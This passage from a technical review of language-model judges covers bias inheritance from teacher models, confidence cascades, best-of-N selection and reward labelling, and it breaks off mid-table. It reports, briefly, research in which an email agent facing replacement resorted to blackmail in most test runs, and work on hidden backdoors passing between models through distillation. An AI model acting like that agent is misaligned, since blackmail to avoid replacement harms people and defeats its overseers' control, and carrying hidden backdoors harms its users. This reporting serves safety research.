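Verma and colleagues found a limit on how well models judge software agents' tool calls, and larger models didn't overcome it. Their judges scored four things: whether the agent chose the right tools, gave them the right arguments, called them in the right order and covered the whole request. A program computed the correct scores from a known solution. On hard requests, without that solution in the prompt, all six judges reached 77% to 82% agreement with the program, although they ranged from a 20-billion-parameter open model to the largest proprietary ones. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because the measure gives partial credit and a judge that gave every item the middle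 score would get at least 50%.

Changes to the prompt had mixed effects. Asking for step-by-step reasoning added at most 0.3 points. Detailed rubrics added 4.8 to 6.5 points for one pairing of judge and agent, but for another they helped less and made results worse on hard requests. Showing the judge the correct solution lowered agreement by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reference answer usually helps a small evaluator, but a user who switches to a strong general model should check whether it still does.

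### Other languages, and specialists against general models

*M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) extended the Prometheus recipe to other languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4 as the teacher because it wrote more fluently in those languages. It generated instructions, responses and references in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, while the rubrics and feedback stayed in English. The researchers added 80,000 scored translations and trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

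They also compare specialised evaluators with a general open model given only a prompt. MM-Eval consists mostly of text by native speakers, while M-RewardBench is a translation of the English RewardBench into 23 languages. The figure for literary translation is a rank correlation with human judgments. In the last column, the judge picks the best of 30 answers in French, Chinese and Hindi. A score of 50% means its choices are no better than the original answers.

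| Judge | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | RewardBench | Literary translation | Best of 30, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | 64.3% | 75.2% | 74.1% | 0.319 | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted | 68.2% | 80.8% | 82.4% | 0.311 | 54.6% |
| M-Prometheus (14B) | 77.3% | 79.5% | 79.7% | 0.479 | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 71.9% | 85.8% | 86.0% | 0.394 | |

The prompted Qwen2.5-14B beats the larger Prometheus 2 on all three general benchmarks, with its biggest lead in English. It narrowly beats M-Prometheus, the same model after evaluator training, on two benchmarks and clearly loses to it on the rest. Training helped most with translation, detecting unwanted mixtures of languages, and choosing among many answers. Ties may explain part of the result for choosing among answers, because the researchers picked at random among those with the same score.

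The choice of base model mattered more than the languages in the training data. When Pombal and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on the English Prometheus 2 data alone, Qwen scored 10.3 points higher on MM-Eval and 13.6 points higher on M-RewardBench. Adding original text in five other languages raised Qwen's MM-Eval score by only 1.6 points. Two base models designed for many languages, EuroLLM and Aya, did worse than Qwen on all benchmarks except best of 30, where EuroLLM was ahead.

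Translating the English training data into three languages lowered accuracy on MM-Eval by 1.8 points but did not change it on M-RewardBench, which is a translated benchmark. A team that tests its evaluator only on translated examples could therefore miss a weakness that would appear with real readers' questions. The researchers didn't assess feedback in languages other than English, and report poor results from training on translated feedback. The library could use M-Prometheus to score Portuguese replies, but it has no evidence that the evaluator writes good feedback in Portuguese.

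Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and general open models have improved a great deal since. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, a general model beat a much smaller, recent specialist on four of five benchmarks. For a new domain, it now makes sense to try a current general model with a good rubric first. Training a specialist is worth considering if that model fails on a narrow task or if memory is limited. The smallest M-Prometheus, with 3 billion parameters, beat its base model on every test.

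### Sending the doubtful cases to a stronger model

A user can also keep a cheap evaluator for the cases it handles well and pass on the rest. Huang and colleagues call their version CascadedEval. It measures how sure the evaluator was of its output with entropy, which is low when a model gives nearly all the probability to one token and high when it spreads the probability over many. For a judgment *y* with *T* tokens, where *p*ₜ(*w*) is the probability of token *w* at position *t*, the average entropy is

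*H*(*y*) = −(1/*T*) Σ *p*ₜ(*w*) log *p*ₜ(*w*), summed over all positions and all tokens in the vocabulary.

The paper gives entropy as its formula for confidence and treats high values as confident, but entropy rises with uncertainty. It is 0.33 when two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 when each has 0.5. An implementation needs to reverse the sign, or it will keep the doubtful cases and send away the easy ones.

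The second step, calibration, compares the evaluator with the base model it came from. With the sign corrected, the calibrated confidence is

*C*(*y*) = *H*_base(*y*) − *H*_evaluator(*y*).

Suppose the evaluator's entropy is 0.3 on one judgment and 0.5 on another, while the base model's is 0.4 on the first and 1.2 on the second. The evaluator has lower entropy on the first judgment, but that text was predictable even without evaluator training. Calibrated confidence is the reduction in entropy from the base model to the evaluator, so it is 0.1 for the first judgment and 0.7 for the second. The idea is that cases where fine-tuning makes the model much surer resemble the training data.

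Huang and colleagues tested these measures by checking the evaluator's accuracy on the half of the cases where it was most confident. Perplexity is a simpler measure, based only on the probability of the tokens the evaluator wrote. The figures are averages over four test sets.

| How the half was chosen | JudgeLM (7B) | Auto-J (13B) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.4% | 66.8% |
| Perplexity | 73.9% | 70.9% |
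| Entropy | 79.6% | 73.6% |
| Entropy, calibrated | 79.1% | 74.0% |

Entropy works, but calibration doesn't consistently improve on it and requires a second model to process every judgment. Entropy also helped Auto-J less than JudgeLM. Auto-J writes feedback before its verdict, and the average covers every token, so a large part of that average may reflect how sure the model was of its wording rather than its verdict. Prometheus would have the same problem because it also writes feedback first.

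In the full system, GPT-4-1106 judged the half of the cases on which the evaluator was less confident. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 77.5% with JudgeLM and from 69.1% to 77.2% with Auto-J, compared with 78.9% when GPT-4 judged every case. Sending a random half to GPT-4 would have given about 74%, so choosing the cases by confidence adds roughly three points.

At current prices, many users could send everything to the stronger model instead. The method also reduces privacy somewhat, unless the second judge is a large open model running on the user's own machines.

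### A check before deployment

Suppose the library wants to use its evaluator on Portuguese replies about copyright. Its old validation results don't apply to these replies, so it needs to repeat the validation described earlier, with some extra steps.

1. List what has changed. Here the subject and the language are new, and probably the rubric. If the chatbot now runs on a stronger model or holds longer conversations, those belong on the list too.
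2. Collect real questions from each part of the new domain and have qualified people grade the replies. For *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal work, the researchers sampled at least 10% of the questions in each area of law and had three legal experts grade every response. A percentage is a risky rule for a small collection. A tenth of 200 questions is 20, and 75% agreement on 20 cases could mean a true rate anywhere from 53% to 89%.
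3. Run several candidates on the same replies, including the current evaluator, a current general open model with the same rubric, and the evaluator's base model if it can produce readable scores. If the base model does as well as the evaluator, the special training isn't helping in this domain.
4. Change one thing at a time. Have a translator put 50 of the Portuguese cases into English and score both versions. If agreement with the experts is good in English and poor in Portuguese, the language is the problem. If it is poor in both, the evaluator probably doesn't know enough about copyright, and translating its input won't help.
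5. Include pairs of replies in which the same chatbot was right once and wrong once. These show whether the evaluator notices errors of law when the two replies are equally fluent.
6. If a second judge will take the doubtful cases, set the cut-off on one part of the sample and test it on another. Check some of the confident verdicts as well, because an evaluator in an unfamiliar subject can be sure and wrong.
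7. Keep the graded replies. When the chatbot gets a new model, add 100 of its replies to new questions, have the experts grade them, and run the comparison again.

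## Testing whether the student copies the teacher's style preferences

Evaluators often prefer responses that are long, neatly formatted or confident, even when those responses are worse. A common explanation is that they learned this from their teachers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, states as fact that a student judge inherits its teacher's preference for longer responses. A student has copied the preference only if a teacher without it would have produced a student with less of it, so finding the same bias in GPT-4 and Prometheus doesn't prove that Prometheus copied it.

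### Other ways to get the same bias

The base model may have had the bias before any evaluator training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. They had the models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while the Gemma models did the same for words about relationships, such as "love". The two became close only after training on roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and models built on Qwen still differed from both at that point. Auto-J trained on only a few thousand judgments, so its base model could easily have influenced its preferences. But one-word answers can't test for a preference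 about length or formatting.

The training responses are another possible source of style preferences. If the better responses are usually longer, any student will learn to associate length with quality, whoever wrote the feedback. The Feedback Collection evens out response lengths to prevent this, but its good and bad responses may still differ in tone or detail. People's preferences can also enter the data. In PRIMEAPE, human annotators chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons, and in Auto-J's training set, the verdict on every comparison matches a human verdict.

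A student can also learn a shortcut that its teacher never used. Suppose the more polished response is the better one in 80% of training pairs, and the teacher judges only content. A student that always picks the more polished response will agree with this teacher 80% of the time. On a test where the worse response is always more polished, the student will get every pair wrong, and it will seem to have copied a preference for polish that the teacher didn't have. A student is most likely to learn this shortcut when it has few training examples or is too weak to check the content.

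### When the worse answer looks better

LLMBar tests whether a judge can tell which response follows the instruction. Each item in its four adversarial sets pairs a correct answer with a wrong one that looks better, for instance because it is longer or more fluent. Huang and colleagues ran the released evaluators on LLMBar. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Evaluator | Ordinary pairs | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
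|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J (13B) | 70% | 21% | 22% | 47% | 24% |
| Prometheus (7B) | 53% | 22% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| JudgeLM (7B) | 62% | 23% | 26% | 47% | 28% |
| PandaLM (7B) | 59% | 17% | 22% | 43% | 26% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 62% | 27% | 42% | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-4-1106 | 94% | 64% | 77% | 77% | 75% |

A student that reproduced this GPT-4 model's verdicts exactly would score between 64% and 77% on the adversarial sets. Auto-J scored 21% to 47% and Prometheus 17% to 33%, so imitating GPT-4's verdicts can't fully explain their errors. PandaLM, whose teacher was GPT-3.5, did about as badly as these two.

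Imitation could still be part of the cause. GPT-4's accuracy also fell on the adversarial sets, so an answer's appearance probably influences its verdicts too. A student might learn from GPT-4's feedback to value depth and detail without learning to check first whether the answer is on topic, which would make the preference more harmful in the student than in GPT-4.

The students' scores also look worse than they are, because 50% isn't quite the right baseline. Auto-J's prompt allows ties, which count as wrong here. Auto-J was right on 70% of the ordinary pairs, so at most 30% of its verdicts on them were ties. If its tie rate was no higher on Neighbor, it picked the worse answer at least 49% of the time and the better one 21% of the time, which is still a strong bias. The evidence against Prometheus is weaker. Huang and colleagues asked it to score two responses at once, which it hadn't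 been trained to do, and it was right on only 53% of the ordinary pairs. Up to 47% of its outputs on those pairs could have been ties or unusable. If that share was also 47% on Manual, its score of 33% there would be better than chance.

The much smaller DeBERTa beat all four fine-tuned evaluators on every adversarial set. Huang and colleagues suggest that models trained to generate fluent, wordy text come to prefer such text when they judge, which would make the base model the source of the bias. However, it isn't clear what they trained DeBERTa on, because they write that they fine-tuned it "on LLMBar" but refer to a section that describes training on the four evaluators' own datasets. If they used LLMBar examples, DeBERTa was trained on the kind of example it was tested on, unlike the other evaluators. If they used the evaluators' data, the result partly contradicts their explanation,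 because a model that doesn't generate text still scored below 50% on three of the four sets. Testing Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna without the evaluator training would be more informative, since it would show how much bias they already had.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the style of response pairs that people had compared. Gemini 2.0 Flash added a feature, such as a confident tone, to the worse response and removed it from the better one, keeping the rest of the content as close to the original as it could. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked the pairs, and the researchers kept only those in which it still chose the response people had preferred.

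The first four columns of numbers show how often a correct verdict became wrong after the change. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts for all 12 kinds of change, including response order and mentions of gender or race. It subtracts the verdicts that became correct from those that became wrong, because an inconsistent judge changes many verdicts in both directions.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Specific detail | Net loss of accuracy |
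|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J (13B) | 73.8% | 61.9% | 45.5% | 75.1% | 21.0 points |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 51.2% | 53.2% | 68.4% | 68.6% | 20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 36.2% | 42.2% | 23.3% | 15.9% | 10.4 points |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, prompted | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 45.5% | 21.5 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 2.1 points |

Auto-J and Prometheus 2 are clearly sensitive to style. Zhou and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning encourages judges to rely on superficial features, but they didn't test Llama-2-13B-Chat or Mistral-7B, the models these two evaluators started from. They also didn't test GPT-4, the teacher, so their results can't show whether the two evaluators share its style preferences.

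The two students also differ, though GPT-4 models wrote the feedback for both. Length misled Auto-J far more often, while a confident tone had more effect on Prometheus 2. If both had simply copied GPT-4's preferences, their weaknesses should be more alike. The even lengths in Prometheus 2's training data may have made it less sensitive to length, but its newer base model could explain this equally well.

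### One base model, different teachers

The most direct evidence that students inherit their teacher's preferences comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They fine-tuned the same Mistral-7B model on Auto-J's training pairs, once with GPT-4's feedback and verdicts and once with GPT-3.5's. A later experiment used Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher. They tested the students on ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena and on part of a dataset from *OffsetBias* (2024), a project on judges' biases. In that part, GPT-4 was told to go off topic, include errors or leave things out when writing the worse response in each pair, and other models wrote the better one.

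| Teacher | Chatbot Arena | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained Mistral) | 46.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4 | 58.3% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.5% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5% | 36.0% |

All three teachers improved the student's accuracy on ordinary pairs by about the same amount, but they had very different effects on OffsetBias. The base model and the training responses were the same, so the differences must come from the teacher, apart from chance variation between training runs. The base model also contributed to the low accuracy on OffsetBias, since Mistral was already 18 points below chance without training, and training on GPT-4's judgments lowered its accuracy by another 14 points.

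Liu and colleagues then kept only the examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict, so that the students differed only in the feedback they learned from. With training pairs from Auto-J's data, the gap between the students on OffsetBias shrank from 8.7 points to 5.0. With pairs from the Preference Collection, it grew from 6.1 points to 7.3. They conclude that both verdicts and feedback carry the bias. The evidence for feedback is good, since a gap remained with both datasets, but only the Auto-J result supports the conclusion about verdicts.

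They attribute the bias to GPT-4's preference for its own responses. The Preference Collection results suggest a broader explanation, that a student can learn to favor the qualities GPT-4's feedback praises. GPT-4 wrote both responses in every pair in that dataset, so a student can't learn from them to prefer GPT-4's answers to another model's. In the examples Liu and colleagues examined, GPT-4's feedback praised depth, citations and informativeness, and its student praised vivid, knowledgeable answers that were off topic.

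This could also explain why GPT-4's student was more biased than GPT-3.5's. On EvalBiasBench, a small test from the OffsetBias project, GPT-4o was right 86.9% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 45.0%. If students inherited their teachers' errors, GPT-3.5's student should have been the more biased one, assuming that the GPT-4 model used as teacher was about as robust as GPT-4o. GPT-4 can favor depth safely because it usually detects when a deep answer is wrong, but a 7-billion-parameter student often doesn't.

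Other comparisons of teachers are less informative. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a small set of judgments from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.0 Flash, then gave every student the same reinforcement learning. Style and the other changes flipped 10.8%, 12.1% and 14.1% of the students' correct verdicts to incorrect ones, respectively. The reinforcement learning directly rewarded students for resisting these changes, so it probably removed much of what they had inherited from their teachers.

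None of these studies includes a student trained only on human labels. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) has a similar control in a legal task, in which a model must pick the correct holding (the rule a court decided on) or abstain if it isn't listed. The decision model Jev wrongly abstained 26.2% of the time. Qwen3-8B did so 24.6% of the time after training on Jev's probabilities, but only 7.2% after training on the correct answers. A student can therefore copy a teacher's habit closely. However, Jev writes no feedback, and abstaining is a simpler habit than preferring a style.

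### Traces of a teacher in its students' writing

A related bias appears when one model both writes a chatbot's training data and judges the chatbot. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained student chatbots on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then used the same three models as judges. If GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%, the average for that student is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure exceeds it by (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%. The preference leakage score is the average of this excess over the two students.

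With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with Qwen2.5-14B. Both high scores involve Gemini, so part of the effect may come from Gemini's preferences differing from those of the other two models, rather than from a general tendency of judges to prefer their own students.

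Style accounts for some of the effect. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their characteristic style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting lowered it by almost the same amount. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students' writing carries traces of their teachers.

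The judges in this study were general models with prompts. Li and colleagues also count a judge as related if it was trained on the generator's outputs, as Prometheus was on GPT-4's, but their inheritance experiment tested the reverse case, in which the data generator descended from the judge. A team that uses a GPT-4-trained evaluator to compare a GPT-4-trained chatbot with a rival should still be cautious, because the evaluator and the chatbot may have learned the same idea of a good answer.

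A student can also pick up a teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them, which is called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which a model told to love cats wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers sometimes developed the same preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found this transfer in eight more tasks when the teacher and student shared a base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extended the finding to capabilities and hidden backdoors, though the effect depended heavily on the exact setup.

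Subliminal learning is unlikely to pass GPT-4's style preferences to Prometheus or Auto-J because their base models are unrelated to GPT-4. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer between OLMo and Qwen in both directions and found none. For example, a Qwen student named dogs 10.1% of the time before training and 5.2% after training on the outputs of an OLMo teacher that preferred dogs. Subliminal learning is a more realistic concern when an evaluator is trained on judgments from a copy of its own base model. GPT-4's feedback openly praises the qualities it favors, so a student could learn those preferences without subliminal learning.

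### Length and family bias in general models

Prompted judges give a rough idea of the bias a user would face without a distilled evaluator. In PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues found that the judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, 4.7 percentage points more often than people did. For overall quality, this gap was −0.2 points when the responses were within 25% of each other in length, but +9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. The gap was larger for naturalness (6.5 points) than for relevance (1.4 points).

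These figures are more useful than a raw measure of preference for length because longer answers can be better, and people often choose them too. The figures still don't isolate the effect of length, since longer answers tend to contain more information.

Mikhailov and colleagues also tested 12 pairings of a judge with a response model from its own family. In nine of them, the judge favored the related response by 5.2 to 11.0 points, most strongly when GPT-5 judged GPT-4's answers. Family membership doesn't fully explain the pattern, since GPT-4o-mini favored its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavored GPT-4's by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 slightly disfavored its own.

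Newer models are still biased. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that, across 12 tests of different biases, the median language-model judge of 2026 changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5. Replacing Auto-J with a current general model would probably reduce style bias, but the user should still measure what remains.

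### An experiment that could settle the question

A proper test would train three copies of one base model on the same real response pairs, one with judgments from teacher A, one with judgments from teacher B, and one with human labels alone. The teachers need clearly different preferences, which the researchers should measure before training. If both teachers favored long answers equally, their students would be alike whether or not they had copied their teachers.

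The test pairs would have the same content in two styles. For a library chatbot, one version might tell the reader in two sentences to log in with a card number and click "Renew". The other might give the same steps under headings, with a friendly introduction. A model unrelated to either teacher would do the rewriting, and people would check that it had not added or lost any information. Each evaluator would compare the versions in both orders. These results are invented:

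| Model | Picks the longer version |
|---|---|
| Teacher A | 75% |
| Teacher B | 55% |
| Base model, untrained | 62% |
| Student trained on human labels | 64% |
| Student of A | 70% |
| Student of B | 60% |

If *b* is the share of longer versions that a model picks, the students have inherited

(*b*(student of A) − *b*(student of B)) / (*b*(teacher A) − *b*(teacher B)) = (70 − 60) / (75 − 55) = 50%

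of the difference between their teachers. The other rows show where the rest of the bias comes from. The student of A is 20 points above an even split. The base model accounts for 12 of these points, and training on the responses and human labels for another 2, which leaves 6 for the teacher. In this example, teacher A passed on a real preference, but most of its student's bias was already in the base model.

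Training two more students would separate the effect of the teachers' feedback from that of their verdicts. Both teachers would explain the human verdicts instead of giving their own, so any difference between the students would come from the feedback. Repeating the training with 3,000 and 30,000 examples would show whether the bias shrinks with more data, as it should if it came from shallow learning.

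A second test set would have the same answers rewritten in each teacher's style, to separate a preference for polish from a preference for teacher-like text. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) offers a sensible rule for such comparisons, which is to flag favoritism only if a judge differs from an unrelated control judge in the predicted direction and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

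Detecting a real difference between 70% and 60% with 80% probability takes about 350 independent test pairs for each student. The researchers should also train each student several times from different random seeds, because two runs could easily differ by a few points.

### Reducing the bias

The simplest remedy is to change the teacher. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, using Qwen2.5-7B instead of GPT-4 as the teacher raised accuracy on OffsetBias from 18.2% to 36.0%, with little loss on Chatbot Arena. Their own method, AGDe-Judge, keeps GPT-4 but adds a second model as an assistant. It first uses a model trained on verdicts that GPT-4 and the assistant agreed on to remove examples in which the supposedly better response isn't clearly ahead. The assistant then lists serious flaws in both responses and rewrites GPT-4's feedback to account for them.

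With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, AGDe-Judge reached 39.1% on OffsetBias. Filtering the examples without rewriting the feedback gave 27.4%, and rewriting without filtering gave 33.5%. The gain depends on how large a lead the filter requires. A threshold of 5 gave the 39.1%, but thresholds of 0 and 10 gave 27.7% and 23.9%. The paper compares these thresholds on the same test, so 39.1% is probably an overestimate, and it is still below chance.

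Builders can also add training pairs in which the worse response has the attractive style. In *OffsetBias*, such data raised a judge's accuracy on EvalBiasBench from 66.3% to 85.0%. Zhou and colleagues combined similar data with reinforcement learning, and the share of Qwen2.5-7B's correct verdicts that became wrong fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without that data lowered the share only to 20.7%.

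Zhou and colleagues' judge may have overcorrected. It was right on 72.1% of the original pairs but 77.4% of the restyled ones, although the restyling was meant to make them harder. In the restyled pairs, the worse response always has the attractive features, so a judge can gain accuracy by penalizing them. Builders should include pairs in which the better response has the headings or the confident tone, or they may replace one style bias with its opposite.

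Asking an evaluator that is already in use to be fair helps little. Li and colleagues tested remedies by having GPT-4 judge human-labeled pairs in which one response came from a student of GPT-4. They measured how much more often the judge wrongly chose the student's response than wrongly rejected it. This difference was 17.8 points at first, 18.3 with a prompt intended to reduce the bias, 18.7 when the responses were paraphrased, and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Calibration, which adjusts the judge's output using a separate set of examples, reduced it to 7.3.

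## Using the evaluator as a reward signal

An evaluator's verdicts can also be used to choose which responses a user sees or to train another model. These uses differ in how strongly they optimize for the evaluator's scores, so the same evaluator can be good enough for filtering data but not for reinforcement learning. Filtering only removes bad examples from a dataset, while best-of-N selection picks the highest-scoring of several responses. Training on preference pairs labeled by the evaluator changes the policy itself, and reinforcement learning keeps changing it in whatever direction raises the score.

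### Filtering training data

How well a filter works depends on the data as well as the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator accepts 90% of good examples and 10% of bad ones. If 20% of the collection is bad, 2.7% of the accepted examples will be bad. If 80% of the collection is bad, 31% will be. Accepting a bad example does more harm than rejecting a good one, because it teaches the policy something wrong rather than just wasting data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, reports that judges that apply rubrics mostly err by accepting bad examples. For one weak judge, the rate of wrong acceptances was 10.3% on medical rubrics and 19.8% on scientific ones, while the rate of wrong rejections was 6.8% and 4.4%. A stricter cut-off is therefore often worthwhile, even though it rejects more good examples.

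In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) compared strict filtering with reinforcement learning, using the same judge for both. They had Qwen 3.6-27B, a general open model that reasons before its verdict, judge its own responses. For the filter, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 14,274 prompts about difficult choices, with a document in its context describing how it should behave. The researchers dropped every response that broke any section of the document, then, for each prompt, kept the remaining response that met the most rubric criteria.

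Fine-tuning on the filtered responses lowered the model's score for carrying out harmful requests from 22.6 to 14.8, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 14.9. In tests where an email agent about to be replaced could commit blackmail and other unethical acts, the rate of such acts fell from 79.1% to 3.8% with filtering and to 9.0% with reinforcement learning. The judge was not responsible for all of the reduction seen with filtering, because fine-tuning on unfiltered responses, also written with the document available but to a different set of prompts, had already reduced the rate to 11.6%.

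### Picking the best of several responses

The gain from best-of-N depends on how well the evaluator ranks responses to the same prompt. Suppose quality and scores both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of *r* among those responses. If σ is the standard deviation of quality, the average gain over a random response is

gain = *r* × *m*(*N*) × σ,

where *m*(*N*) is the average maximum of *N* draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.03 for four responses, 1.42 for eight, 1.77 for 16 and 2.07 for 32. With an *r* of 0.5, choosing among 32 responses gains about as much as perfect selection among four.

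Li and colleagues tested Auto-J on 116 prompts, with up to 32 responses per prompt from each of two 7-billion-parameter models. GPT-4 rated the chosen responses. The last row shows results for the ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs as Auto-J.

| Selector | Llama-2-Chat, N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | Vicuna, N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J | 8.21 | 8.33 | 8.34 | 7.49 | 7.74 | 7.97 |
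| Open-Assistant reward model | 8.17 | 8.28 | 8.25 | 7.51 | 7.69 | 7.66 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.20 | 8.14 | 8.14 | 7.28 | 7.29 | 7.32 |
| Reward model, same pairs | | | 8.42 | | | 7.94 |

Auto-J and the reward model trained on its data are about equally good at choosing responses. The reward model leads by 0.08 on Llama's responses and trails by 0.03 on Vicuna's, and with 116 prompts neither gap means much. Auto-J's ratings correlate much better with GPT-4's, but this did not make it clearly better at choosing. Someone who only needs to choose a response can use the reward model without waiting for Auto-J to write a critique of each one.

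Grading with GPT-4 is also circular here, because Auto-J was trained on judgments GPT-4 wrote. A high grade may mean that Auto-J picked a better response, or only that it learned to pick the kind GPT-4 grades highly. The reward model has a weaker form of the same advantage, because it was trained on pairs where GPT-4's judgments matched people's. Human ratings of the chosen responses would settle whether Auto-J's picks are better, but the paper has none.

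Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, avoided most of this circularity by using mainly problems with checkable answers, in mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each judge chose among ten responses from one model. One of the ten was the greedy response, which the model writes by always taking the most likely token, and it is often better than a random sample. The researchers measured

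*h* = (judge's choice − greedy response) / (best possible choice − greedy response).

| Judge | *h* |
|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.193 |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | −0.107 |
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | −0.079 |
| Skywork-Critic (8B) | 0.039 |
| Best reward model | 0.113 |
| SFR-Judge (70B) | 0.171 |
| Skywork-Critic (70B) | 0.177 |

Prometheus 2 chose better than chance, but a user would have done better taking the greedy response without a judge. The two Skywork judges, which write no critiques, differ by only about 4 points on RewardBench, yet the larger one was far more useful here. Zhou and colleagues point out that RewardBench pairs responses from different models, so a judge can often pick the winner by its style. In best-of-N, all the responses come from one model and look much alike.

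Newer general models did better on medical and scientific questions. In their study of judges as rewards, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B choose among 4 to 40 responses. The chosen response beat a single ordinary one in all 32 settings, and the average gain rose from 7.8 points with four responses to 17.2 with 40. The final grader used a separate rubric for each question. If the judges also had that rubric, as they did in the training experiments, they could choose responses using the grader's own criteria. Most real requests come without a rubric, so the gains there would probably be smaller.

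### Labelling preference pairs

An evaluator can also label pairs of responses for DPO, the training method described earlier that makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. A wrong label trains the policy to favor the worse response. If 79% of the labels are right and every pair counts equally, the 21% that are wrong cancel out an equal number of right ones, leaving a net 58% that favor the better response.

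Kim and colleagues found roughly this for Prometheus on HHH Alignment, without giving it a reference answer. Their MT Bench test allows ties, and random guessing is right 34.3% of the time.

| Evaluator | HHH Alignment | MT Bench judgments |
|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP reward model | 58.8% | 44.8% |
| ALMOST reward model | 76.0% | 49.9% |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B | 73.8% | 52.3% |
| Prometheus-13B | 79.2% | 57.7% |
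| GPT-3.5 | 78.7% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4 | 88.7% | 63.9% |

HHH Alignment has only 221 pairs. Prometheus got 175 right, one more than GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 got 196. Kim and colleagues suggest that Prometheus could serve as a universal reward model, but left training a policy with it to later work. More training pairs can compensate for random labelling errors but not consistent ones, so an evaluator that favors long answers will train the policy to write them.

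Liu and Wang trained policies with their evaluator, ReVeR, which writes an explanation and a score for each criterion. The 4-billion-parameter ReVeR produced better policies overall than 8-billion-parameter pairwise rubric systems, both when it labelled pairs for DPO and when it supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. Its detailed scores also leave few ties. Only about 5% of the training pairs tied when ReVeR's teacher scored them.

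Accuracy on preference benchmarks did not reliably predict which evaluator would train the best policy. In Liu and Wang's reinforcement learning experiments, the most accurate pairwise system produced a policy that scored lower on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that code can check, than it had before training. In *Checking the Checkers*, a checklist judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but trained better policies.

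### Tied scores in reinforcement learning

In GRPO, the algorithm introduced earlier, the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt and learns from how their rewards differ. The common version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the advantage of response *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation.

Suppose the evaluator gives eight responses the scores 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 5. The six 4s tie with each other in 15 of the 28 possible pairs. The average is 4 and the standard deviation is √(2/8) = 0.5, so each response that scored 4 has an advantage of 0, while the 3 has −2 and the 5 has +2. Eight responses were generated and judged, but the policy learns from only two of them, and it learns nothing useful if those two scores were random errors.

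Combining the judge's score with another reward doesn't help if the judge gives every response in a group the same score. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this for rewards that also depend on whether the solution works. The ranking then depends only on whether the solution works.

The remedy is to average the possible scores by their probabilities, as TrustJudge does. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, give the example of an evaluator that assigns 40% to a score of 3 and 60% to a score of 4. The weighted average is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.6. A response with 60% on 4 and 40% on 5 gets 4.4, although the most likely score for both is 4. With invented probabilities for all eight responses, the group might look like this:

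| Most likely score | Weighted average | Advantage from the most likely score | Advantage from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
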